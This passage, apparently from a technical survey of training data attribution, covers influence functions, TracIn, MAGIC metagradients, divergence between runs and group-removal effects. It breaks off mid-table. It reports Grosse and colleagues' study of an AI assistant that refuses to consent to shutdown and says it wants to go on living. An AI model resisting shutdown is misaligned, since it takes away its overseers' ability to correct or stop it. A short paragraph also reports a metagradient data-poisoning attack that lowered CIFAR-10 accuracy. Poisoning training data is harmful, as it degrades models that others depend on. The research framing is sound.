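The tests that produced 0.46 for SOURCE and 0.96 for MAGIC differ in the models, the amount of data removed and the treatment of randomness, so the gap does not measure how much better MAGIC is. The comparisons within each row are fairer. MAGIC's lead over the existing methods is very large, and its predictions were also close in size to the true losses. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the other methods' predictions to plot them on the same axes.

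Even so, influence functions were at a disadvantage in MAGIC's test, because they ignore the order of the training data, which was the same in every retraining run. Averaging SOURCE or influence functions over ten trained models raised their scores but barely changed TracIn's, so chance differences between runs do not explain most of TracIn's error in this test.

A high score on random subsets also doesn't guarantee an accurate leave-one-out estimate. When Bae and colleagues removed only one example, the correlations dropped sharply for every method, including SOURCE. They attribute this to random variation between the retraining runs. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid that noise by fixing all the randomness, but they report results only for removing 1% or more of the data.

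### Training recipes with usable derivatives

An exact derivative can still be useless for prediction. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, many of the metagradients were infinite and most did not help improve the training setup. The trained model's output changed so erratically with the training data that the derivative at one point gave no information about the output at nearby points.

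Engstrom and colleagues therefore look for training recipes that respond more smoothly. To measure this, they train a model on the original data, again with a small change to the data, and a third time with twice that change. They then check whether each parameter moves in the same direction from the first model to the second as from the second to the third. A parameter that goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.4 does, so it counts as +1. One that goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 0.9 reverses direction, so it counts as −1. They average these scores over all parameters, giving more weight to those that change most overall, and call the result, which lies between −1 and 1, empirical metasmoothness.

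Engstrom and colleagues made training smoother for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 by widening the network, scaling down its final outputs and moving its normalisation layers in front of the activation functions. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones. Smoother versions also gave metagradients that were more useful for altering the training images to make the trained network worse. A full version of this attack, which altered a small fraction of the images, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack reduced it only to 91%. The lower accuracy comes from networks trained on the altered images, which is good evidence that metagradients predict what happens in real training runs.

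The need for a smooth training recipe limits what MAGIC can explain. Retraining an existing model with a smoother recipe produces a different model, so the analysis describes that model rather than the original. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps first makes the rest of training smooth. But the analysis then starts from the resulting model and cannot measure the effect of the data used in those steps. If Wang and colleagues are right about the start of training, those data could include some of the most influential examples.

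### Large changes and many queries

MAGIC calculates the derivative exactly, but it still predicts the effect of removing data by extending a straight line. Its scores were close to 1 when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data and fell as they removed more, up to 20%. Straight-line predictions can also fail for a single example, as in the earlier case where ten visits to an example taught the model the value of $b$.

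Existing guarantees are of limited help here. Hara and colleagues prove an error bound for neural networks, but it grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that does not grow with the length of training if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, but they need further assumptions that simplify real training.

MAGIC's prediction applies to one initialisation and one data order. Repeating the calculation for several seeds and averaging the results would predict the average outcome over new runs, but would take several times as much compute.

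The computation also grows with the number of queries, because each query requires its own backward pass. For a single query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one GPU, or three to five times as long as training the model. EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC, but they can reuse most of their work for later queries. For a thousand separate queries, MAGIC would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. A developer who only wants each example's effect on the average loss over those thousand queries needs just one pass, because differentiating the average loss gives the average of the individual derivatives.

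### When the model generates its own training data

All of these methods assume that removing an example leaves the other training data unchanged. This is not true in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own outputs and the rewards they receive. Removing an early example changes the model, which may then produce different outputs to learn from.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, A and B. It chooses A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ starts at 0. Answer A gets a reward of 1 and B gets 0. Training raises $\theta$ by $1-p$ after the model chooses A and leaves it unchanged after B. In the first step the model chooses A, so $\theta$ rises to 0.5 and $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.622. In the second step, $\theta$ rises by 0.378 if the model chooses A again, so the expected final value of $\theta$ is $0.5 + 0.622 \times 0.378 = 0.735$.

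If we remove the first step, $\theta$ is still 0 when the second begins. The expected final value changes for two reasons:

| Calculation | Expected final $\theta$ | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 0.735 | – |
| First step removed, A still chosen with probability 0.622 | 0.311 | −0.424 |
| First step removed, A chosen with probability 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.061 |

The change of −0.424 is an optimisation effect, because the model learns from the same distribution of answers but starts from different parameters. The further change of −0.061 is a sampling effect, because the model now chooses A less often.

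Ordinary differentiation cannot calculate the sampling effect, even if we replay the run with the same random numbers. Suppose the model chooses A whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below $p$, and the number in the second step is 0.56. The model chooses A when $p$ is 0.622 and would still choose A if $p$ were slightly lower, so the derivative of its choice is zero. But removing the first step completely lowers $p$ to 0.5, and the model then chooses B.

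We can include both effects by differentiating the expected outcome instead of the outcome of one run. Let $f$ be the final result, $\epsilon$ the weight of the example, and $P$ the probability of everything the model generates during training. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial\epsilon}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[f\,\frac{\partial\log P}{\partial\epsilon}\right]$$

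The first term is the optimisation effect, with the generated data held fixed. The second is the sampling effect, which gives more weight to results that become more likely as $\epsilon$ increases. A single run gives just a noisy estimate of the second term, because it has only one sample of what the model might have generated.

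## When runs diverge, and what to predict if training is random

The trajectory derivative reliably predicts the effect of removing an example if the run without it stays close enough to the original that the gradients and curvature are nearly the same at every step. But two neural networks that start out almost identical can drift far apart during training, and then a derivative that is exactly right for a tiny change can be badly wrong for removing an entire example.

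### How far two runs can drift apart

Schioppa and colleagues prove a limit on the drift in their Theorem 3. Take two runs of stochastic gradient descent with the same initial parameters, data order and other random choices, and give one example an extra weight $\epsilon$ in the second run. The theorem assumes that both runs stay in a bounded region, that the extra weight changes the gradient by at most $C\epsilon$, and that the gradient changes by at most $A$ times the distance moved. The constant $A$ therefore limits how strongly the loss can curve, upwards or downwards. If $d_t$ is the distance between the two runs at step $t$, then

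$$d_{t+1} \le (1+\eta_t A)\,d_t + \eta_t C\epsilon$$

Each step adds a new push of at most $\eta_t C\epsilon$ and can enlarge the existing distance by a factor of $1+\eta_t A$, which is at most $e^{\eta_t A}$. Over a whole run these factors multiply. With $S$ for the sum of all the learning rates, the theorem gives

$$d_T \le C\epsilon S\left(1+e^{2AS}\right)$$

This bound covers the worst case, in which the loss curves downwards as strongly as possible in every direction. In the earlier example with a curvature of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and 50 steps, $S$ is 5 and the bound is about 110,000 times $C\epsilon$. The actual shift is at most 0.995 times $C\epsilon$, because the upward curvature shrinks it at every step.

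The derivative's prediction fails when the runs get far enough apart to reach regions with different curvature. Fast growth alone does not make it wrong. If the curvature is negative but constant, the shift grows exponentially and the recursion still predicts it exactly, because doubling $\epsilon$ doubles the shift at every step.

Suppose a model has one parameter and the loss $\tfrac{1}{4}(\theta^2-1)^2$, which has valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0. The first training step leaves $\theta$ at 0.01, but without one of its examples it would have left $\theta$ at −0.01. Training then continues on this loss in very small steps:

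| Summed learning rate | $\theta$ in the original run | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.074 | −0.147 | −0.147 |
| 4 | 0.479 | −0.738 | −0.958 |
| 10 | 1.000 | −0.00004 | −2.000 |

Near the ridge, the downward curvature enlarges the shift, and the derivative grows with it. By the end, the original run has reached the bottom of its valley, where upward curvature erases any tiny shift, so the derivative is almost zero. But removing the example put the other run on the far side of the ridge, so it ended in the other valley. If leaving out the example had moved $\theta$ only from 0.01 to 0.008, both runs would have ended at 1, and the prediction of almost no change would have been right.

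### Predictions that fade

Schioppa and colleagues measured the drift in BERT, fine-tuned on film reviews, and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. As in their test of TracIn's formula, they continued training from a checkpoint with extra weight on 16 examples. They compared the parameters at each step with those of a run without the extra weight. Both runs used the same batches in the same order and the same random numbers for dropout. The distance grew exponentially with the summed learning rate, steeply at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the distance had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 and a slope between 30 and 130. At BERT's learning rate of 0.00001, the distance in this phase therefore grew by a factor of 1.35 to 3.7 every 1,000 steps.

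The slope depended on $\epsilon$, and this dependence is more damaging to influence estimates than the exponential growth. If the distance were proportional to $\epsilon$, as a derivative assumes, changing $\epsilon$ would move the line up or down without changing its slope.

They then tested how long influence scores stay accurate. They picked 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and continued training from the same checkpoint once for each training example, subtracting a hundredth of that example's loss from the batch loss at every step. At each step, they could compare 512 changes in test loss with the corresponding influence scores, which they had calculated only once, at the starting checkpoint. They repeated the experiment with new examples 25 times for BERT and 9 times for the ResNet.

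For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and took longer to fade. The correlation also faded for the language model T5 and a vision transformer, and the vision transformer's started from a high peak like BERT's. Starting from a later checkpoint did not change BERT's pattern, and using three checkpoints for TracIn did not help. Training BERT with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam slowed the fading.

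One apparent failure had a numerical cause. When Schioppa and colleagues solved for the inverse Hessian with conjugate gradients, the correlation was around zero from the start, because that method requires upward curvature in every direction. For the results above, they used the related conjugate residual method, which doesn't have this requirement.

Because the predictions fade, Schioppa and colleagues argue that influence scores can predict only a limited number of further training steps. They consider it a mistake to judge the scores by retraining from scratch, and want researchers to report accuracy as a function of the number of steps. The experiment supports their view for scores from a single checkpoint. It does not test the trajectory derivative, because the scores leave out how later steps change the shift. That omission alone could make the predictions fade, even if the two runs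 stayed close together, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the divergence they blame.

### One row of text in a GPT-2 run

Speck and Shepard followed the effect of a single change through a whole pre-training run. They trained 32 models, four for each of eight seeds. At step 200, when the learning rate reached its peak, they replaced one row of the batch in three of each seed's four models. The new row was the same 1,024-token text each time, except for a 194-token passage. In one model, the passage was a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer. In another, it was an invented account of a Beatles pianist, and in the third, random characters. The fourth model, the twin, kept the original row.

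Speck and Shepard kept the four models with each seed identical up to step 199. They also chose the two prose passages so that the resulting changes to the batch's gradient differed in size by only 0.14%. To measure whether a model had learned its passage, they compared the two prose models with each other, because each differs from the twin in the whole row. This choice mattered because, in comparisons with the twin, the largest effect at the end of training was a 0.052-nat difference on a passage the model had never seen, which they attribute to drift shared by all the altered runs.

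Fifty steps after the change, each prose model had a small advantage on its own passage. By the final step, the estimated advantage was 0.0095 nats for the invented passage and −0.0093 for the true one. Neither estimate is detectably different from zero, but only the test on the invented passage could rule out an effect as large as the early one. An idealised TracIn score would still count the whole gain from step 200.

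The parameters, meanwhile, kept moving apart. For the invented passage, the average distance from the twin was:

| Step | Distance from the twin |
|---|---|
| 199 | 0 |
| 249 | 1.4 |
| 299 | 8.7 |
| 5,049 | 220 |
| 9,535 | 237 |

The distance grew sixfold in the fifty steps after step 249, but by only 8% in the second half of training. Real runs can stop diverging long before they reach a bound like Theorem 3's, though the falling learning rate probably explains part of the slowdown. The difference in training loss between the altered runs and their twins fell from about 0.001 at step 200 to 0.00007 at step 210, then rose to about 0.01 by step 300 and ended near 0.0015. Anyone who stopped measuring at step 210 would have wrongly concluded that the disturbance was dying out.

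To see how much the drift mattered, Speck and Shepard mixed the final parameters of each altered run with those of its twin in various proportions, and measured how far the loss of these mixtures rose above a straight line between the losses of the two models. The largest rise averaged 0.15 nats, compared with 4.9 nats between models with different seeds. In terms of the two-valley model, no high ridge separated the altered run from its twin. Neither the rise nor the distance depended much on which passage the model had seen, so the displacement persisted but carried no detectable trace of what the text said.

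The evidence comes from one model size, one injection step and one pair of prose passages. Speck and Shepard preregistered only one main comparison, which tested whether the rise in loss differed between the true and the invented passage. They found no detectable difference. They added the measurements on the passages themselves later.

### When the seed matters more than the example

In the GPT-2 runs, a new seed moved the final parameters much further than a new row did, so comparing two single runs with different seeds would tell us little about the row's effect. Vary and colleagues model each retraining run's outcome as an average value plus random noise, and note that researchers commonly average five or more runs on the same data to reduce the noise.

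Five runs are usually far too few to measure the effect of deleting one example. Suppose the query's loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and we average $m$ runs with the example and $m$ runs without it. The difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. To measure an effect of $0.1\sigma$ with a standard error of $0.05\sigma$, we need 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

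Using the same seeds on both sides of a comparison reduces noise if a seed affects both runs in the same way, which is less likely once the runs have diverged. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, the two prose models with the same seed had almost uncorrelated rises in loss relative to their twin, so pairing by seed barely improved the comparison.

Influence scores also vary between runs, because they depend on the trained model and often on random approximations. Li and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over the same 50 seeds as the measured effects. They also chose their 50 training examples at random before calculating any scores, so that they didn't test only the examples a method ranks highest.

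### Predicting a distribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* makes the randomness part of the question. Training on a dataset produces a probability distribution over final models, and each run draws one model from it. Let $P$ be the resulting distribution of the query's loss, and $P_{-z}$ the distribution when we train without $z$. The distributional influence of $z$ is

$$\Delta(P, P_{-z})$$

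where $\Delta$ is some measure of the difference between two distributions. The simplest choice is the difference between their means, which is the leave-one-out effect averaged over seeds. Another is the change in variance. A third is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the outcomes in one distribution to turn it into the other.

Suppose a query's loss is 2 in every run that trains on a particular example. Without that example, the loss is 1 in half the runs and 3 in the other half. Removing the example leaves the mean loss unchanged but raises the variance from 0 to 1, and the Wasserstein distance between the two loss distributions is 1. Comparing only the means would show no influence, even though including the example gives every run the same loss.

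*Distributional Training Data Attribution* reports a similar case in a small regression task, where the example with the largest effect on the mean was not the one with the largest Wasserstein influence. The measures also disagreed when the researchers ranked 20 random subsets of the training data by the effect of training without part of the data. The top tenth by mean and the top tenth by variance overlapped by 8% for networks trained on the concrete data and 11% for those trained on MNIST, close to the 10% expected from two unrelated rankings. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because the researchers estimated each variance from only 50 runs.

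To predict the new distribution without retraining on the smaller dataset, we can train many models on the full dataset and calculate the trajectory derivative for each. Let $r_T$ be the derivative with respect to the fraction of the example's weight removed, multiplied by $n$ as in the influence formula. Adding $\frac{1}{n}r_T$ to each model's parameters gives an approximate sample of models trained without the example. For long runs, under the assumptions of the earlier theorem on very long runs, we can use the influence function's shift for each model instead of $\frac{1}{n}r_T$, as long as the flat directions don't affect the query.

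A separate theorem derives influence functions without following the training steps. It assumes that training produces parameters $\theta$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta R(\theta)}$, where $R$ is the training loss and a larger $\beta$ concentrates the models near the lowest loss. For large $\beta$ and a small change in an example's weight, shifting each model by its influence function matches the new distribution better than any other smooth shift. The proof also assumes that the example's loss is the same at every global minimum. An example that makes training more likely to end near one minimum than another violates this assumption, and shifting each model slightly near its own minimum would not capture that effect.

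### What averaging recovers

On the distributional view, earlier studies may have had poor leave-one-out results because the effect of a deletion, though predictable, is too small to see in a few noisy runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* tests this with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The researchers removed single training examples, retrained with many seeds and compared the results with predictions for one query. The correlation was close to zero with single runs, but approached 0.9 when they averaged both the predictions and the outcomes over hundreds of seeds. They drew the seeds for the original and retrained models independently, so the result does not depend on matching the runs.

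The poster for *Distributional Training Data Attribution* concludes that influence functions can predict leave-one-out effects too, and that they did badly before because researchers used too few samples. But the leave-one-out test used trajectory derivatives, so the evidence for influence functions is indirect. It rests on the theorem and on their close agreement with trajectory derivatives late in training on the same dataset. Running the same test with the influence formula, especially in a larger network, would make the case stronger.

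The model with two valleys shows how averaging can help even when the derivative fails for an individual run. Suppose $\theta$ starts at a uniformly random point between −1 and 1, and leaving an example out of the first step lowers $\theta$ by 0.02. Runs that would have started between 0 and 0.02 now end in the other valley. They make up 1% of all runs, and the final $\theta$ of each falls by 2, so the average final $\theta$ falls by 0.02.

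The average trajectory derivative predicts this fall exactly. In most runs the derivative is almost zero, but it is enormous in the few that start very close to the ridge. At a summed learning rate of 10, about one run in 10,000 accounts for 90% of the average. Someone who averaged only a few hundred runs would probably miss all of these and predict no effect. Averaging therefore takes more runs when the outcome depends more sharply on the starting point. The success on the concrete data suggests that the derivatives there were much less extreme.

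The average describes what to expect when a developer trains a new model with or without the example, so it does not explain the behaviour of an existing model.

### Consistent scores across seeds

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (*F-INE*, 2025) define an example's influence by how easily one could tell from a run's outcome whether the run included it. They argue that the mean is not enough to rank examples. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and changes nothing in the other nine, so the average gain is the same. Someone who trains once can count on a gain only by removing the first, but someone who trains many times and keeps the best model would do better to remove the second.

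Their score comes from a statistical test that guesses whether the example was missing. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which the test wrongly reports it missing and $\beta$ the rate at which it fails to notice that it is missing. The score is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. Error rates of 5% and 20% give a score of about 2.5. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, $\mu$ is the distance between their means in standard deviations. Panda and colleagues use a version of the central limit theorem to argue that a process with many similar training steps comes close to this case, so one number is enough to rank the examples.

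Estimating $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of retraining runs. The f-INE algorithm instead follows one run and repeatedly computes gradient products between the query and random batches, some with the example and some without it. It treats the two sets of products as samples from the two distributions. It also trains an auxiliary model and subtracts that model's products to reduce the dependence between samples.

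To show that existing scores can change with data order, Panda and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST twice, changing only the positions of two images. One image's score was high when it came early in the order and much lower when it came later. For each method, they then compared the sets of examples selected under different seeds, dividing the number of examples in both sets by the number in either. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn were much less consistent than f-INE by this measure.

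Another test of f-INE used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions that included 50 biased ones about Joe Biden or about abortion. Relative to their size, f-INE's scores varied 64% less across three seeds than those of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. More than 60% of the biased instructions about Biden were in the top fifth of f-INE's ranking, compared with 44% for LESS. On mislabelled MNIST images, f-INE's advantage over TracIn was only 0.05%.

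These experiments show that f-INE gives stable rankings and can find bad data. Panda and colleagues did not test whether its scores predict the result of retraining without an example. Stable rankings do not establish this, because scores that agree across seeds can share the same error. The gradient products come from different points in one run, whereas the definition concerns the outcomes of many runs. The products also leave out how later steps change an example's effect.

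### Why some predictions fade and others do not

Schioppa and colleagues' correlations for BERT fell to about zero, while MAGIC's predictions stayed close to the results of retraining. The tests differ in several ways:

| Test | Prediction | Change to the data | Randomness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schioppa and colleagues, BERT | Scores at the starting checkpoint | One example down-weighted | Same in both runs | High, then about 0 |
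| MAGIC, ResNet-9 | Derivative of the whole run | Random 1% removed | Same in both runs | 0.96 |
| *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, small network | Derivative of the whole run | One example removed | Averaged over hundreds of seeds | Close to 0.9 |

Fixed randomness cannot explain the difference between the BERT result and MAGIC's, because both tests kept the data order the same. It does explain why MAGIC did not need averaging. The clearest difference is that the BERT test used scores from the starting checkpoint, which become outdated as training continues, while MAGIC used a derivative of the whole run, which includes every later step.

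The size of the change probably matters too. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so removing one lowers its average weight per step by 1/50,000. Schioppa and colleagues subtracted a hundredth of an image's loss at every step, which is a change about 500 times as strong. MAGIC's test removed the same total weight, 1% of the data, but spread it over 500 random images. If those images' gradients are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their combined push is about 22 times weaker than if the same total weight came from one image. A weaker push is less likely to carry a run across a ridge, and MAGIC's scores fell when the test removed more data.

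Engstrom and colleagues had also found training recipes whose outcomes respond smoothly to changes in the data, which keeps nearby runs from diverging erratically. Schioppa and colleagues used more standard recipes, and their fitted slopes suggest that BERT's response was not proportional to the change. An exact derivative might therefore have failed on their BERT run as well. Testing this would require calculating the exact derivative for that run and varying the example's weight and the length of training separately.

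Divergence also cannot easily explain why the ResNet's correlation never rose above about 0.3. After one short step of gradient descent, the runs have barely separated, and the change in a test example's loss should be nearly proportional to the gradient product. So the correlation should start close to 1, unless a single step greatly changes the test example's gradient. Schioppa and colleagues suspect the architecture is the cause, because the vision transformer reached a much higher peak on the same task, but they did not test this.

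## Removing many examples, and tests in language models

Most questions about training data concern more than one example. A developer might want to know what a model would be like without one publisher's articles, or without every web page that repeats a certain rumour. Scoring each example separately and adding up the scores gives the wrong answer when examples can substitute for one another, even if each score comes from retraining the model without that example.

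### Two copies of one example

Suppose a model has one parameter and a weak penalty, $0.05\theta^2$, which pulls it towards 0. Each copy of a training example adds the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, which pulls it towards 1. With $k$ copies, the total loss is

$$0.05\theta^2 + \frac{k}{2}(\theta-1)^2$$

and its minimum is at $\theta = k/(k+0.1)$. Two copies give 0.952, one copy gives 0.909, and no copies give 0.

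With both copies present, each has a gradient of −0.048 and the Hessian of the total loss is 2.1. The influence function therefore predicts that removing one copy lowers $\theta$ by 0.023 and that removing both lowers it by 0.045. Removing both actually lowers it by 0.952.

| Estimate of the effect of removing both copies | Fall in $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Influence function, added over the copies | 0.045 |
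| Influence function with Rubinstein and Hopkins' leverage correction, added over the copies | 0.087 |
| Retraining without each copy in turn, added over the copies | 0.087 |
| Retraining without both copies | 0.952 |

The leave-one-out effects are exact, but their sum is 91% smaller than the effect of removing both copies. As long as one copy remains, only the weak penalty keeps $\theta$ from fitting it exactly, so $\theta$ stays close to 1.

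Pruthi and colleagues argue against measuring influence by deletion because deleting one copy is likely to have no effect, even though the copies together are influential. TracIn avoids this problem because it divides the fall in loss during training among the examples. If each of the two copies carries half of the penalty and training starts at 0, the loss on a query with value 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.001, and the two copies' idealised scores add up to the entire fall.

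However, the argument is only an objection to deleting one copy at a time. To find out what the model would be like without a text, we have to remove every copy, and retraining without both copies gives the right answer. Credit, by contrast, can overstate the effect of removing copies. If a third copy belongs to someone else, TracIn could still give most of the credit to the first two, even though removing them would lower $\theta$ only from 0.968 to 0.909.

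The whole group can be hard to find because real datasets contain near-copies as well as exact ones. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of near-copies in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of these pairs, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 formed 100 families of five, with an original and four copies, each with one token of the answer changed.

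For each record, the experiment compared the average loss on it between models that had trained on it and models that had not. Training on a unique record lowered the loss by 1.41, while training on a record with near-copies lowered it by only 0.50. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-copies much more closely, scoring 0.36 against 0.07 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the true text. The effect of single deletions therefore wrongly suggests that the models memorised these answers less well than the unique ones. The experiment probably understates the problem, because each near-copy was missing from half of the runs.

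Meeus and colleagues also found that a low ratio between the two largest influences on a record can indicate that the record has near-copies. For a unique record, the most influential training record had on average 9.1 times the influence of the next, but for a record with near-copies the ratio was only 1.3. When they looked for low ratios in CIFAR-10, they found nearly identical photographs.

### Groups in linear models

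Two copies with no other examples to support them are an extreme case. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how large the errors in the sum of influences are on real data. They trained penalised logistic regressions on five datasets, including the hospital, spam and digit data from Koh and Liang's 2017 experiments. For each dataset, they assembled 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and compared the predicted effect of removing each group with the actual effect of retraining without it. To make the test difficult, they chose many groups whose members had similar features or gradients, or all strongly influenced the same test example.

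The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were between 0.89 and 0.99. The predicted sizes were often far off. They were usually too small, though not consistently so for groups whose removal improved the test loss. For linear models, then, adding up influence scores is a reasonable way to find which of several groups matters most, but not how much it matters.

To explain the underestimates, Koh and colleagues compare the influence function with a Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the examples that remain. Suppose we remove $k$ identical copies of an example with features $x$ from a linear classifier. The Newton estimate of the change in a prediction is the summed influence multiplied by

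$$\frac{1}{1 - k\,\phi''\,x^\top H^{-1}x}$$

where $\phi''$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the classifier's output, and $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss, including the penalty. In the example with two copies, $\phi''$ and $x$ are both 1 and $H$ is 2.1, so the factor is $1/(1-2/2.1) = 21$. Multiplying the predicted fall of 0.045 by 21 gives the true fall of 0.952.

The factor is large when few of the remaining examples constrain the model in the same direction as the removed ones. If it differs between groups, even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose a second parameter, $b$, has the same weak penalty and ten training examples, two with value 1 and eight with value 0:

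| Group removed | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies that determine $\theta$ | 0.045 | 0.952 | 21 |
| The two examples with value 1 that affect $b$ | 0.159 | 0.198 | 1.25 |

For a query that depends equally on $\theta$ and $b$, the influence function ranks the examples that affect $b$ higher, although removing the two copies has nearly five times the effect. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets with similar failures, including some where the influence function and the Newton step had opposite signs. They could not explain why influence functions worked so much better on real datasets.

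A Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every group. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derive a cheaper correction that reuses the original inverse and takes one further Hessian-vector product. Let $m$ be the parameter change we get by adding up the influences, $p$ the fraction of the training data removed, $H$ the average Hessian of all the examples and $H_U$ that of the group. Their estimate of the change is

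$$\frac{1}{1-p}\left[m + \frac{p}{1-p}\left(H^{-1}H_U - I\right)m\right]$$

The factor $1/(1-p)$ accounts for the smaller number of examples that remain. The second term in the bracket accounts for a group whose share of the curvature is larger or smaller than its share of the examples. Suppose two training examples have the loss $\tfrac{3}{4}(\theta-4)^2$ and two have the loss $\tfrac{1}{4}\theta^2$. The fitted $\theta$ is 3, and removing the first pair lowers it by 3, to 0. Adding up the influences predicts a fall of 0.75, dividing by $1-p$ raises this to 1.5, and the full formula gives 2.25. The formula is undefined if the group is the whole dataset, as it was with the two copies.

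In a logistic regression on MNIST, the correction raised the estimates' correlation with retraining by over 55% when half the training data was removed. It made little difference for small random groups. For groups drawn from a single class, the gain was at least 15% at every size, because removing similar examples moves the parameters further in one direction.

In a small neural network with two hidden layers, both the plain sum and the corrected version underestimated the effects and did not correlate significantly with them. MAGIC's much better results for neural networks came from removing random examples, whose effects are easier to predict because the remaining data usually contain similar ones. Linear datamodeling scores also come from random subsets, so a high score is weak evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing every copy of a document.

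### The passages that looked relevant in 2023

Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so researchers often present the training passages with the highest influence scores instead. They might be claiming that these passages look relevant to the query, that they contain the fact or pattern the query depends on, or that the model would behave differently without them. Each claim needs a different test, and a list can pass one test but fail another.

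Grosse and colleagues made the best-known lists of influential training passages in 2023. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to go on living and learning. For an 810-million-parameter model, all of the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the query but had little or nothing to do with it. For example, one was about a governing coalition in Israel that had "no right to continue existing".

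For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with the query but had a similar theme. The highest-ranked passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal is sorry that the crew has to leave. Another described a man close to death in the desert, and a third was a comic dialogue between the body parts of someone with chronic illnesses. Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise at a more abstract level.

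The passages in the lists look relevant, but Grosse and colleagues did not train a model without them. The assistant that refused was fine-tuned, but they computed the scores on pre-trained models, so they could not see any effect of the fine-tuning data. They could also search only a fraction of the pre-training data, and the rest may have contained passages with more influence. They found that influence was spread over many passages, so removing only the top few would probably have changed little.

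### Recovering sentences that carry a known property

In the November 2026 experiment described earlier, Sindlinger and colleagues used filters to find the sentences that carried a fact or one of four grammatical patterns, then compared models trained with and without those sentences. If only the model trained with them handled a query correctly, the researchers took the sentences to be the source of its ability and checked whether influence scores ranked them highly.

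The models had the architecture of GPT-2 and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. A model passed a grammatical test if it gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one:

- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Polarity items, words that normally need a negation or a question: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
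- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Questions: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right, with and without the relevant sentences in its training data. Guessing would score 50%.

| Pattern | 68 million tokens | 130 million | 1.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 58.1 / 61.7 | 59.6 / 56.9 | 74.7 / 30.5 | 75.0 / 49.9 |
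| Polarity items | 34.0 / 18.0 | 41.0 / 26.0 | 73.0 / 46.0 | 86.0 / 54.0 |
| Quantifiers | 91.7 / 68.5 | 97.1 / 87.5 | 98.1 / 93.4 | 98.1 / 91.3 |
| Questions | 21.8 / 12.6 | 22.0 / 19.5 | 39.3 / 27.8 | 58.7 / 44.5 |

At 5.6 billion tokens, filtering reduced performance on three of the patterns to roughly chance. It had much less effect on quantifiers, perhaps because the filter missed some of the relevant sentences.

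Filtering also had a small effect on learning facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. Sindlinger and colleagues tested only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences, and counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first under three wordings. One pair of models trained on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed texts, and the other pair trained on Wikipedia.

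| Training data | Facts tested | Learned with / without the sentences | Only the full model right | Only the filtered model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 601 | 18.8% / 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% / 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the last column to interference between facts. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw can make it easier for a model to choose Prague as the Czech capital. But they trained each model with only one seed and gave the full and filtered models different data orders, so chance may have played a part. If chance caused all 158 reversals on Wikipedia and works equally in both directions, it would also account for about 158 of the 261 facts that only the full model got right, and the full model may not have learned those facts from the filtered sentences.

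They then ranked about five million sentences for each query with gradient similarity (the plain gradient product at the finished model), TrackStar and K-FAC. The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Each sentence's score was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the percentage of the top ten sentences that contained the pattern, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

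| Pattern | Queries | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
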